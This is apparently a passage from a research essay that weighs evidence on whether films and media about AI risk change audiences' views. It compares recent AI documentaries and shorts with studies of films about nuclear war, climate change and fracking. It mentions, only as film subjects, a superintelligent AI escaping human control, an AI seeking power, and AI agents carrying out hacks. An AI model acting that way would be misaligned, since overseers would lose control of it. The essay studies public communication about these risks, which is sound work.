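Nick Holt's British film *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* (2026) premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York on 6 June. It tells the history of AI through the people who built it, chiefly Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis. Weitzman (2026), in *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*, describes scientists and entrepreneurs who have dramatically changed their minds about AI over the years, and finds the people more frightening than the technology. The festival billed the film as a "thriller-paced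 reckoning" with ambition and rivalry.

This structure lets Holt present a warning as part of a biography. Hinton saying that his "main mission now is to warn people" means more to viewers who have just watched him build the thing he is warning about. But someone who accepts the warning for that reason is still trusting Hinton, and the film also stars Hassabis, who continues to build AI. The title is a joke that the film explains only in its last moment. According to New York Theater's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* (2026), Holt asked an AI for a catchy name for a documentary about people's concerns, and it replied with this title.

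*The Thinking Game* (2024), directed by Greg Kohs, is about what AI might do for science. Kohs followed Hassabis and his colleagues at Google DeepMind for several years, during which they built AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Biologists had worked on this problem for half a century. The film has the plot of a sports documentary. The team enters an international contest and wins, but finds that its predictions are not accurate enough to be useful. It starts again, succeeds two years later and gives the results away. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

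In *The Thinking Game*, Kohs could film a benefit of AI as it happened, with real setbacks and a measurable result, while directors of films about catastrophe have only forecasts. Viewers who compare the film with *The AI Doc* are therefore comparing an achievement with an argument. Kohs's film also shows AI research almost entirely from inside Google DeepMind. The company later released it for free on its own YouTube channel, which it probably wouldn't have done if the film had made it look reckless.

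| Film | Who speaks | Risks | Benefits | Request to viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Doc* | Campaigners, optimists, critics of both, three company heads | Extinction, misuse, deepfakes, inequality, job loss | Mostly general promises of progress | Contact politicians, support a treaty, share the film |
| *Ghost in the Machine* | About three dozen academics and other critics | Bias, exploited workers, environmental damage | Not its subject | Learn the history, host a screening |
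| *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* | People who built AI, including Hinton and Hassabis | Ambition, rivalry and the possible destruction of humanity | Hassabis's belief in AI's historic importance | Consider whether AI will save or destroy us |
| *The Thinking Game* | Hassabis and colleagues | A minor theme | Protein structures and faster science | No political request |

Most of these films feature Hinton, Hassabis or Bender, but none gives all their positions equal time. Watching one film is therefore a bit like reading one compiled statement, except that a director who interviews several camps, as Roher did, appears to have surveyed the field.

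### The dispute over *The AI Doc*

Muldowney and Bender call *The AI Doc* "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". They argue that people who predict extinction and people who predict paradise both assume that companies are about to create something immensely powerful, and that Roher swings between the two without examining that assumption. Bender is hardly neutral, since she appears in both Sundance films and much prefers the other one. But taking part also means she knows what she was told, and she had agreed to an interview believing that the director wanted to make sense of the debate for his audience.

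Muldowney and Bender's best evidence is two claims that go unchallenged in the film. One speaker says that AI can generate images "from scratch", when these systems depend on huge collections of pictures that people made. Another says that AI can find the patterns of the entire universe, much as a language model learns where full stops go. The filmmakers could have corrected the first claim and questioned the second with a line of on-screen text. Muldowney and Bender also cite a report in *Variety* that the publicity teams of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were impressed, which they take as proof that the film lacks credibility. The report is weaker evidence than that, because the publicists might equally have been relieved that the interviewer was polite.

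Their broader complaint in January, that the film treats imaginary technology as real, has held up less well than the factual corrections. By October, as Democracy Now! noted, AI-driven hacks and other incidents had alarmed many people who study the subject. These incidents don't show that extinction is likely, but they make it harder to dismiss the warnings as science fiction.

Zvi called the film "a brilliant piece of work", for some of the same reasons that Muldowney and Bender disliked it. All three describe the director, Roher, as swayed by whoever he is talking to. Zvi considers this a strength because Roher doesn't hide it. He reads the second part as openly a quest to stop panicking rather than to find the truth, and thinks viewers can see that the optimists offer good cheer instead of arguments. Zvi agrees that Roher didn't grill the company heads, but doubts that he had the technical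 knowledge to do it well.

Much of the disagreement is about how an ordinary viewer responds to a claim that nobody on screen contradicts. Zvi thinks that a careful observer will notice the missing arguments. The writer Aella did notice them and was angry with the optimists. But both already knew the debate, and Zvi admits to being far from the target audience. Someone who has never thought about AI might reasonably take a successful entrepreneur's confidence as a sign that the entrepreneur knows something.

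The gap could also mislead people in the other direction. The economist Robin Hanson has pointed out that there are better arguments for thinking extinction unlikely than the ones in the film. If nobody makes them, a viewer may conclude that they don't exist. Zvi seems to come close to that conclusion. He writes that there are no good arguments that we have nothing to worry about, though there are some good arguments that our odds are better than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks.

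People on opposite sides of the debate over AI development recommended the film, including Verdon, who wants development to go faster, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants it to stop. Such agreement is unusual and probably counts in favour of the film's fairness, though it could also mean that each side simply enjoyed the scenes featuring its own views. Critics such as Bender, who reject the terms of that debate altogether, liked the film less.

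Mainstream reviewers mostly liked *The AI Doc*. On Rotten Tomatoes, 86% of its 57 reviews were positive, compared with 75% of 20 for *Ghost in the Machine*. That percentage counts any favourable review, however mild, and both films averaged 7.4 out of 10. Engadget's reviewer thought *The AI Doc* had more anxiety than rigour and offered little to people who follow technology, but recognised that it was meant for those who use ChatGPT occasionally and don't know why it's controversial. The reviewer also wanted more from Gebru, whose argument about the politics of Silicon Valley appears only briefly.

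Focus Features describes the film modestly, as one father-to-be's attempt to understand the world his child will inherit. A lack of technical depth is a limitation, but it doesn't contradict that description. It does fit poorly with the film's introduction at Sundance, where, according to Muldowney and Bender, a programmer said it had "a strong sense of informational integrity". Although the film has "optimist" in its title, making it does not seem to have reassured Roher. In October, more than six months after its release, he told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and struggling to compartmentalise what he had learned.

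### What reviews and ticket sales leave out

No viewer survey or experiment on any of these four films seems to have been published. The closest evidence of their effect on audiences is the occasional critic's account of their own reaction. The reviewer in Hell Gate's *A New AI Documentary Wonders* went from laughing at stories about AI to feeling that they knew too much, over two weeks in which they also watched Holt's film. Friends had started this change on a long drive, so it can't be attributed entirely to the film.

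Critics can report whether a film held their attention and seemed fair, but watching films to the end is their job. Ticket sales count people who already wanted to spend an evening on AI. If those people resembled the Harvard audience, which put the risk of catastrophe at 50% before Soares spoke, even a very persuasive film could change few minds.

Home viewing raises a further problem for *The AI Doc*, because people who stop early get a different message from those who finish. Someone who stops after half an hour has probably seen the warnings and little of the reply. Someone who stops after an hour may remember the optimists best, and only those who finish hear the call to act. The film could frighten the first group, reassure the second and mobilise the third, yet an average across all viewers might show almost no effect.

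A researcher could test the film's effects fairly cheaply. It is on several streaming services, so the researcher could pay people to watch and randomly assign them to the whole film, a version that stops before the call to action, or a documentary on another subject. A month later, the researcher could ask how worried they were, to test whether the film had persuaded them, and why an AI with a harmless goal might still seek power, to test whether the animation had conveyed Ladish's explanation.

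## What films about other dangers did to their audiences

Researchers have surveyed audiences of films about nuclear war and climate change, and have tracked protests after screenings of a film about fracking (extracting gas by pumping water and chemicals into rock). Concern usually rose, but opinions about policy often didn't change, and most of the measured effects disappeared within a few months. Campaigners sometimes cite these films as proof that cinema can move the public, which is a stronger claim than this research supports. Trippenbach and colleagues, for instance, list *The Day After* and *An Inconvenient Truth* among films that raised an issue's salience and mobilised people.

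### Who chose to watch

In *The Age of Stupid* (2009), an old man in the ruined world of 2055 looks through archive footage and asks why people didn't stop climate change when they could. The film's makers said they wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists. *Lights, camera … action?* (Howell, 2011) surveyed 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema just before and after they saw it. Before the film, 82% were already "very concerned" about climate change and 62% had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on it, so there were few people in the audience to convert.

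After the film, 83% of viewers were very concerned, which was not a significant increase. When Howell asked directly whether the film had made them more concerned, 83% said yes. Some of them had already chosen the highest rating before the film, so the scale may have missed a real change. But sympathetic viewers may have wanted to give the film credit, which is the problem Graham and Coppock found with self-reported attitude change.

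The Hollywood disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming abruptly causes an ice age, drew a more general audience. Howell reports that only 5% of one British sample went out of interest in climate change or environmental films, whereas 61% of the Edinburgh audience gave concern about climate change as their main reason. In Germany, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) found that 36% went out of interest in the climate and nearly as many because they liked disaster films.

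Leiserowitz (2004), in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, surveyed Americans a week before the film's release and again four weeks later. In a later essay, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of people who had seen it were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. He adjusted for demographics and politics and still found that viewers were more worried and more supportive of climate policy. The adjustment can't rule out that worried people were likelier to buy a ticket, though the British figures suggest that this mattered less than it did for *The Age of Stupid*. Even if the film caused the whole gap, only about a tenth of Americans saw it, so its direct effect on national opinion would be small:

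*11 percentage points × 10% of the population ≈ 1 percentage point*

Leiserowitz nevertheless concludes that a fictional film can have social impact "at scale". This is defensible, since one percentage point is about three million Americans, but a change that small would be hard to detect in a national poll.

### What viewers came away believing

Viewers could become more concerned about a danger without understanding it better. Lowe, Brown and colleagues' *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006) found that British viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* became more concerned about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events. They also had trouble separating the science from the fiction. Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge surveyed some cinemagoers before the film and others after it. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), those who had seen it wanted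 to spend more on reducing emissions but were less likely to understand the science.

Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), which is largely a filmed lecture, did better in this respect. In *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, Nolan (2010) studied cinemagoers and students and found that watching the film increased all three.

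*The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, had by far the largest audience. About 100 million people watched when the American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*, describes how groups campaigning for a nuclear weapons freeze got advance copies and organised viewing parties, while conservatives predicted mass hysteria. Both sides were largely wrong about how viewers would react. Anti-nuclear doctors had cleared their schedules for distraught viewers the next day, but the telephone hotlines stayed mostly quiet.

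In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, both before and after it aired. They found no great change in views about nuclear war or weapons. The number of people who contacted Congress, the White House and anti-nuclear groups showed no sign of a new mass campaign. The one surprise was a shift that helped President Reagan, whose policies the film's critics had expected it to damage.

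One reason may be that the film didn't address the main doubt about a freeze. As many as eight in ten Americans already supported one in 1982, according to Overpeck, but about as many suspected that the Soviet Union would cheat. Showing a nuclear attack on Kansas doesn't settle whether a treaty or a larger arsenal would better prevent one. Straight after the film, ABC interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who argued that the purpose of American weapons was to prevent nuclear war. Someone convinced of the danger by a film about AI could likewise conclude that their own country needed to win the AI race.

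Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked more about feelings and intentions, and found substantial changes. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, were less keen to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. This counts somewhat against the common warning that frightening people without giving them a sense of control will paralyse them, although people who say they will act may not do so.

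### How long it lasted

Howell contacted the Edinburgh audience again after 10–14 weeks, and 162 people replied. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement.

| Statement about climate change | Before the film | Straight after | 10–14 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel motivated to do something | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| I can help stop it getting worse | 86% | 94% | 88% |
| I do as much as I can | 65% | 53% | 58% |
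| It's worth lobbying politicians | 89% | 91% | 83% |

The increases in motivation and sense of control disappeared. The fall in the third row is arguably a success, since it suggests that some viewers had decided they were doing too little, and part of it remained at the follow-up. Faith in lobbying (fourth row) ended up lower than before the film. Howell thinks this may be because a scandal over British politicians' expenses had broken in the meantime. A comparison group would have helped to test that explanation.

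Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*, followed up again with the same people about 15 months after the screening. The 104 who replied showed no lasting rise in concern, motivation or sense of control. At the first follow-up, 20 of them had said that because of the film they would not fly for their holidays that year. Nine flew anyway; Howell would have expected ten if their plans had made no difference. People who had planned not to fly for other reasons were more likely to keep to their plans.

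Some participants who said at the first follow-up that they were doing something for reasons other than the film said a year later that they had started or increased it because of the film. A campaign that collects such testimonials will probably overstate its film's influence. Nolan found that students who were willing to act after watching *An Inconvenient Truth* had not necessarily done so a month later.

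*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) provides the best evidence on real behaviour because it doesn't rely on what viewers say about themselves. Jacobsen used sales records from Carbonfund, a nonprofit that sells carbon offsets. People who buy offsets pay towards projects that cut emissions, to compensate for their own. He compared sales within ten miles of the US postcode areas where cinemas showed *An Inconvenient Truth* with sales further away. Sales in the two groups had followed similar trends before the film's release. In the two months after it, sales in the nearer areas rose by about 50% relative to the others, and the effect was strongest closest to the cinemas.

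By October, five months after the film's release, the difference was close to zero. It didn't turn negative, as it would have if people had only bought early what they would have bought later. Most offsets lasted a year, so satisfied buyers would have renewed the following summer, but there was no second rise then. A specific renewal reminder might have helped, but Carbonfund did not send one.

The 50% increase was also from a small base. Carbonfund sold 544 offsets in the nearer areas during those two months, and Jacobsen attributes 182 of them, worth $16,150, to the film. Assuming that other sellers benefited equally, he estimates a national effect of 117,000 tons of carbon dioxide, about what 5,500 American households emitted in a year. He acknowledges that this is tiny, and that the film could only have mattered much by changing opinion more widely.

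Whether it did is unclear. He cites a Pew poll in which the share of Americans who believed that human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006. Gallup found a much smaller rise on a similar question, from 58% in March 2006 to 61% a year later, which could be sampling error. The share who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 36% to 41% over the same year, but it had already risen by eight points in the three years before. Later events could also reverse any gain. Smith and Leiserowitz report that the share of Americans who believed global warming was happening fell by 14 points between 2008 and 2010.

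All this resembles Coppock's general finding that persuasion fades quickly at first, except that in Edinburgh there was almost nothing left to measure.

### Viewers, publicity and organised groups

Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found after *The Day After* appeared in their whole sample, including people who had not watched it. The researchers suggest that the publicity was partly responsible. The publicity might also help explain why Crossen and colleagues found so little change. Americans had been hearing about the film for weeks by the evening of the broadcast, so any effect of the publicity would already have shown up in the "before" interviews.

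But people who hadn't watched the film had also been following other news. The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva that same week, and a survey taken before and after the film can't separate its effect from that of the walkout. Americans also feared nuclear war before the film. Powell notes that survey measures of how imminent they thought such a war was had peaked in 1982.

The timing of web traffic around *The Day After Tomorrow* is clearer evidence that publicity matters. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart found that visits to climate websites rose from ten days before the film's release until 19 days after. Viewers can't have caused the early part of that rise, because hardly anyone had seen the film yet. Two organisations that waited until the release date to launch their sites missed the first week of interest.

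The strongest case for organised groups is *Gasland* (2010), in which Josh Fox visits people living near gas wells and films them setting fire to their tap water. *No Fracking Way!* (Vasi, Walker and colleagues, 2015) followed 3,322 cities and towns in four eastern states from July 2010 to May 2013. It recorded when *Gasland* was screened within five miles, when activists held an event against fracking, and when the local government banned fracking.

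Vasi and colleagues' estimates imply that anti-fracking events were about 45% more frequent in the two months after a screening, not counting the day of the screening. Over four months the increase was only about 19%, so almost all of the effect seems to have come in the first two. Screenings also predicted bans, but less strongly once the researchers accounted for protests. They conclude that the film led to bans by helping activists mobilise. However, accounting for protests shrank the estimate by only about a fifth, just enough to make it statistically insignificant, so protests explain at most a small part of the link.

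The film's effect is hard to isolate, mainly because activists often arranged the screenings. A group planning a campaign might show *Gasland* a month before a march that it would have held anyway. Vasi and colleagues controlled for population, politics, income and the number of nonprofit organisations, and got similar results when they compared matched towns. That makes a real effect more likely, but they couldn't measure what activists were already planning. Towns with more nonprofits of any kind had more protests and were more likely to pass bans, which suggests that a film needs local people to make use of it.

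A film may also matter because of one particular viewer. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that *The Day After* "left me greatly depressed" and persuaded him that nobody could win a nuclear war. Tristan Harris hopes *The AI Doc* will have this sort of effect on the people who control AI. But Reagan, much like other viewers, drew his own conclusion from the film. He responded by speeding up research on missile defence, and he still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on foreign policy.

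### Was nuclear war easier to imagine?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public tends to avoid messages about extinction, but that a film about nuclear war succeeded because nuclear war was close to people's own experience in 1983. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, schoolchildren knew the pictures, and many millions of people remembered the bombing of the Second World War. Audiences could therefore connect the film to their own lives, which psychologists find makes information easier to remember and engage with. Nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover, so Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that a film about one would work as well.

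The difference is real, but *The Day After* is a poor example of its effect. Crossen and colleagues found that the film barely changed opinions about weapons, even if the danger it showed was easy to imagine. The argument also fits Europe and Japan better than the United States, where any viewer under 38 had been born after the war and very few had seen a bombed city. ABC made the danger familiar by setting the story among ordinary families in Kansas. Filmmakers could do something similar with AI.

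The climate films suggest that people can become more concerned about a danger they haven't lived through. *The Day After Tomorrow*, which depicts a sudden ice age, made British viewers more concerned, and American viewers were more likely than non-viewers to think that warming could cause one. But the British viewers also came away thinking extreme events were less likely, which is roughly what Trippenbach and colleagues would predict for a danger that resembles a blockbuster plot. *Gasland* fits their argument best because tap water is familiar to everyone. But familiarity is only one possible explanation for the film's effect, since it also gave people a local target.

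AI is probably less remote than it was when Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025. The recent hacks by AI agents are not comparable to Hiroshima, but they give directors real events to show.

Reaching a large audience may be a bigger obstacle for films about AI risk than helping viewers imagine the danger. Researchers mostly study films that were already famous, and Vasi and colleagues point out that most of the hundreds of political documentaries released each year generate little discussion or activism. *An Inconvenient Truth* took about $22.5 million in American cinemas in four months, compared with about $1.3 million for *The AI Doc* in its first two weeks.

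The earlier films also left viewers with something they could do locally or immediately. In 2006 a viewer could buy an offset that evening, and a Pennsylvania resident could ask the town council for a ban. A viewer who wants an international treaty on AI has no comparable step to take. The nearest local equivalent is probably opposing a data centre, but stopping one would do little to prevent a loss of control.

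## Short films and news clips, and whether video beats text

Short films and news clips can reach people who would never watch a full documentary about AI. But a few minutes leave little room for explanation, so makers of dramatised shorts tend to pick one idea and tell a story in which it has already come true.

### *Slaughterbots*

*Slaughterbots* lasts 7 minutes and 47 seconds and opens with a product launch, where the head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, shows off a tiny drone that recognises faces, takes evasive action and carries an explosive charge. It blows open a mannequin's skull. Terrorists soon get hold of the drones and carry out mass killings around the world. Stuart Russell then appears as himself to tell viewers that people can still prevent this.

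Russell explained the film's origins in an interview with Crowder (2017). He felt that campaigners were failing to get the danger of autonomous weapons across to either the public or officials. The campaigners feared that once nobody has to pilot each drone, an attacker can launch as many as they can buy, which turns a small weapon into a weapon of mass destruction. A senior US defence official had addressed a different worry, solemnly assuring Russell that such weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue system in the *Terminator* films. Russell wrote a one-page outline, a production company replaced most of it, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film.

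The product launch was the production company's idea, and it is effective because a salesman has a reason to explain how the drone works. It also lets the film make claims that nobody has to defend. The chief executive boasts that nothing can stop his drones. When Crowder asked whether this was true, Russell replied, "Well, of course, he would say that", and added that he knew of no effective countermeasures. A viewer can't tell which of the character's claims Russell would make himself.

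*Slaughterbots* had more than 2 million views by late December 2017, about a month after its release, according to its best-known critic, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre had earlier led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he calls the film great propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban.

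Scharre accepted that the technology existed, but Mind Matters (2018) reports that he objected to the film's other assumptions: that governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them works, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. An article would have to state these assumptions, so a reader could question them one at a time, but the film makes them part of the plot.

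*The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes the conclusion of the filmmakers' published reply. They and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. They added that an arms race would shift power from states, which are constrained by treaties and trade, to groups that aren't. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) partly agreed. He cited a recent attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and predicted larger and more autonomous attacks, but doubted that such groups could reach the scale of mass destruction. By then the dispute was largely about scale, which a film can't help settle because its makers can show any number of drones.

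In 2021 the Future of Life Institute released a sequel, *if human: kill()*. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, answered critics who had called the original unrealistic by pointing out that armed forces had since used such weapons in battle. This is a good answer to anyone who thought the technology impossible, but it doesn't address Scharre's doubts about terrorists and defences. The sequel does more than the original to present a solution, a treaty along the lines the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends. The newsletter also gave readers something to do straight away by asking them to sign an Amnesty International petition before a United Nations meeting on the subject.

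### *Writing Doom*

A superintelligent AI escaping human control is harder to dramatise than a drone attack, because nobody knows what it would look like. Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom* (2024) avoids this problem by following people who are trying to imagine it. In FlickList's synopsis, the writers of a television show have to make an artificial superintelligence the villain of their next season. A newcomer from machine learning research helps them work out how and why it might threaten humanity.

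The writers need a villain whose behaviour makes sense, so they have reason to ask why a machine would harm anyone and how it could win. A sceptical viewer would probably start with the same questions. The film can also be funny, which is difficult in a film about massacres. Shepherd discusses its humour, writing concisely and getting feedback in the Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024).

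A 27-minute conversation is also cheap to film. *Writing Doom* reportedly cost less than $20,000, not counting Shepherd's own time, and drew about half a million views in roughly its first year. Abramovitch and Chen's method converts those views to about 4.5 million minutes watched, two fifths of the figure for *The AI Doc* after two weeks in American cinemas.

The main weakness of the format is that one person writes both sides of the argument. The optimists in *The AI Doc* chose their own words, even if the director then edited them, but a scripted sceptic can only raise objections the scriptwriter thought of, and gives in when the script requires it. Someone who knows the field may notice a missing objection, but a newcomer will probably assume the characters covered the important ones.

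### Does science fiction mislead people?

A broader complaint is that stories about evil machines make people afraid of the wrong things. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have accused campaigners of exploiting such stories by calling the weapons "killer robots". The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether this works in an experiment they published in 2018 and describe on the website Good Authority.

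Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the science fiction questions first, which reminded them of the genre before they gave their views. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference. Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

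Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and the gap was larger if they had answered the film questions first. Only the keenest fans showed this pattern. Young and Carpenter conclude that most people's opposition reflects real concerns about the weapons rather than scaremongering. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words.

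The experiment is reassuring about labels and reminders, but it doesn't show how a film like *Slaughterbots* affects viewers, because no participants watched one. By 2018 most American adults had already had decades to absorb *The Terminator*, so another mention might have no effect even if the original films had shaped their views. People also don't always know where their fears came from. Fans could equally differ from everyone else because people who already distrust machines enjoy films about them.

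Russell's anecdote about the defence official suggests another possible argument for *Slaughterbots*. The official already had a mistaken picture from fiction in mind, and a more realistic film could have corrected it, even if Scharre was right that parts of *Slaughterbots* were far-fetched.

### Ten surveys of videos and articles

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the most direct test of media about existential risk from AI, a study by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory. Georgiadis ran ten surveys around the end of 2022, each with 50 American or Dutch people from the online platform Prolific. Everyone in a survey saw the same media item and answered questions before and after it.

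Three of the items were videos: one billed as Elon Musk's "last warning", one by the YouTube entertainer PewDiePie, and a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's warnings. The other seven were articles, four from American outlets (CNBC, Salon, Vox and *The Washington Post*) and three from the Dutch newspapers *AD* and *Trouw*.

Georgiadis asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century. Their mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did, which implies an increase of about 10 points for videos and 5 for articles. Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. Georgiadis counted someone's awareness as raised if they added AI to the list or moved it up. The share of participants whose awareness rose averaged 40% and ranged from 26% to 64%, depending on the video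 or article.

The study had no control group, so these changes include any effect of the questions themselves. On the percentage question, Georgiadis also put people whose estimate fell in the same "no effect" category as people whose estimate didn't change. Suppose 100 people give a percentage twice and nobody's opinion changes, but 30 answer a little higher the second time and 30 a little lower. Even if the mean change is zero, this method would count 30% of them as cases of "raised awareness".

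Random noise is a less likely explanation for the results on the list question, because few people mentioned AI to begin with. In the American surveys about 7% did. Even if a fresh 7% mentioned it purely at random the second time, the share who newly added it would be small:

*93% × 7% ≈ 6.5%*

The lowest result for any item was 26%, so the results were not just noise. But people who have just read about AI causing extinction will naturally think of AI when asked to list causes of extinction. A film about another cause, such as volcanoes, would probably have a similar effect on its viewers' lists.

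The change in the mean estimate is better evidence, because decreases in some people's estimates offset increases in others'. It is still imprecise for any single item. In a survey of only 50 people, one person who goes from 10% to 90% raises the mean by 1.6 percentage points.

The comparison between videos and articles is the weakest part of the study. The difference was statistically significant, but that test was based on about 150 viewers and 350 readers, and only three videos represented the format. A different three might have given a different result. The items also differed in speaker, argument and length, and the Dutch articles presumably went to Dutch readers, so the comparison partly mixes the effect of format with that of country.

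It is hard to say why the CNN segment did especially well. One commenter on Otto's post credited Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking but had unremarkable results, while most of the CNN segment was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker. The video may have succeeded because Barrat speaks well.

Georgiadis also found no rise in support for military involvement in AI development. This somewhat eases the worry that fear will make viewers want their own country to win the AI race, though the study measured only immediate reactions.

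### Trusted outlets and longer items

Participants in the first study considered mainstream media more trustworthy than YouTube channels. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more news items on 350 Americans, again 50 per item, and asked whether they trusted the outlet. It also added a question asking them to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| Item | Trusted the outlet | Rise in mean extinction estimate | Rise in mean concern |
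|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* on stopping AI "going rogue" | Over 80% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | Over 80% | About 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | Over 80% | About 9 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | Over 80% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *Time*, Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | Over 80% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
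| Fox News article on a warning from Geoffrey Hinton | 55% | About 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video of the White House's response to concerns | 62% | About 8 points | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggests that reputable outlets are more effective. The concern scores fit that explanation, but the two Fox items also had different content. A White House response to people's worries is a poor test of how well Fox can deliver a warning. The extinction estimates fit less well, since the Fox video raised them about as much as *The Economist* did. The two *Time* articles differed by about 7 points, as large a gap as any in the table, although they came from the same outlet. (Barten runs the Observatory, which to its credit reported that his own article did badly.)

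Both *Time* articles raised concern by 1.3 points, even though Yudkowsky's raised the estimated likelihood of extinction nearly three times as much as the other did. This is one example of concern and risk perception changing separately.

The Observatory also combined the American items from both studies and found that longer articles tended to raise awareness in more people. The relationship was weaker for videos, and there were exceptions, such as *The Washington Post*'s article, which was about as long as Salon's but did much worse. With only 14 items, the pattern is only suggestive, and a longer item also gives people more time to work out what the survey is about.

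### What researchers have measured since

Both studies are more than three years old, and public opinion has changed since. In Otto's surveys of about 300 Americans on Prolific, the share who named AI among their top three extinction risks before seeing any material rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and most recently 24%. Otto calls the method rough and notes that some participants don't take the questions seriously. The last increase is too large to be sampling error, but we can't tell which of the many videos, articles and events caused it. An item tested in 2022 might have a smaller effect today, because more people have already heard the argument.

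Kestin and Soares used the same before-and-after design at Harvard in 2026, so their study has the same main weakness. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* improves on that design with random assignment and a control group, but its participants read sets of five headlines and opening lines, so it can't show whether a clip would have worked better. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to get the same warning about AI as either video or text.

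### The same message on video and on paper

The cleanest comparison of the two formats comes from political messages. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) showed 7,609 Americans a selection from 72 clips, with 48 political advertisements in one experiment and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19 in the other. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned people to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript that described the important visuals, or get nothing. The speaker and the argument were therefore the same in both formats, unlike in Georgiadis's study.

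| Effect, in standard deviations | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events really happened, video compared with transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video compared with transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, transcript compared with nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to share it, video compared with transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
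| Interest in learning more, video compared with transcript | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Video made people noticeably more likely than text did to believe that an event had happened, but only slightly more likely to agree with the message. Across the 72 messages, video's largest advantage in persuasion was smaller than its smallest advantage in belief. Age, party and political knowledge made little difference.

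"Minimal" is a fair description of video's advantage in absolute terms, since 0.08 standard deviations puts the average viewer's agreement above that of only 53% of readers. But the advantage is substantial compared with the effect of text. The rows for agreement add up to a total effect for video of 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, roughly double the effect of the transcript. Georgiadis's figures imply a similar ratio, though this may be a coincidence given the problems with that comparison. A video might well persuade twice as much as a transcript, but its total effect would still be very small.

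Wittenberg and colleagues suspect they overestimated video's advantage, because a transcript is a dull way to present an argument and a good article might do better. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations*, which first appeared in July 2026, supports that suspicion. The researchers tested four ways of presenting a foreign policy scenario: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, a similar long text without images, and a short text.

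The video's effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the text with images, though the researchers had expected it to produce the strongest emotions and the largest changes in policy preferences. By September they had retitled the paper *Let's Get Reel* (2026), replacing "promise" with "limits". All three longer versions beat the short text on every measure except attentiveness, so the amount of detail seems to have mattered more than the format. This fits the Observatory's finding about longer articles. However, the experiment tested only AI-generated video, and a professional production like *Slaughterbots* might have done better.

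Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) also got mixed results in a disinformation experiment with 982 Americans. Real footage presented out of context was more credible and engaging than text when the topic was the Russian invasion of Ukraine, but not when it was the disappearance of flight MH370. AI-generated still images rarely did better than either the footage or the text.

### What video adds

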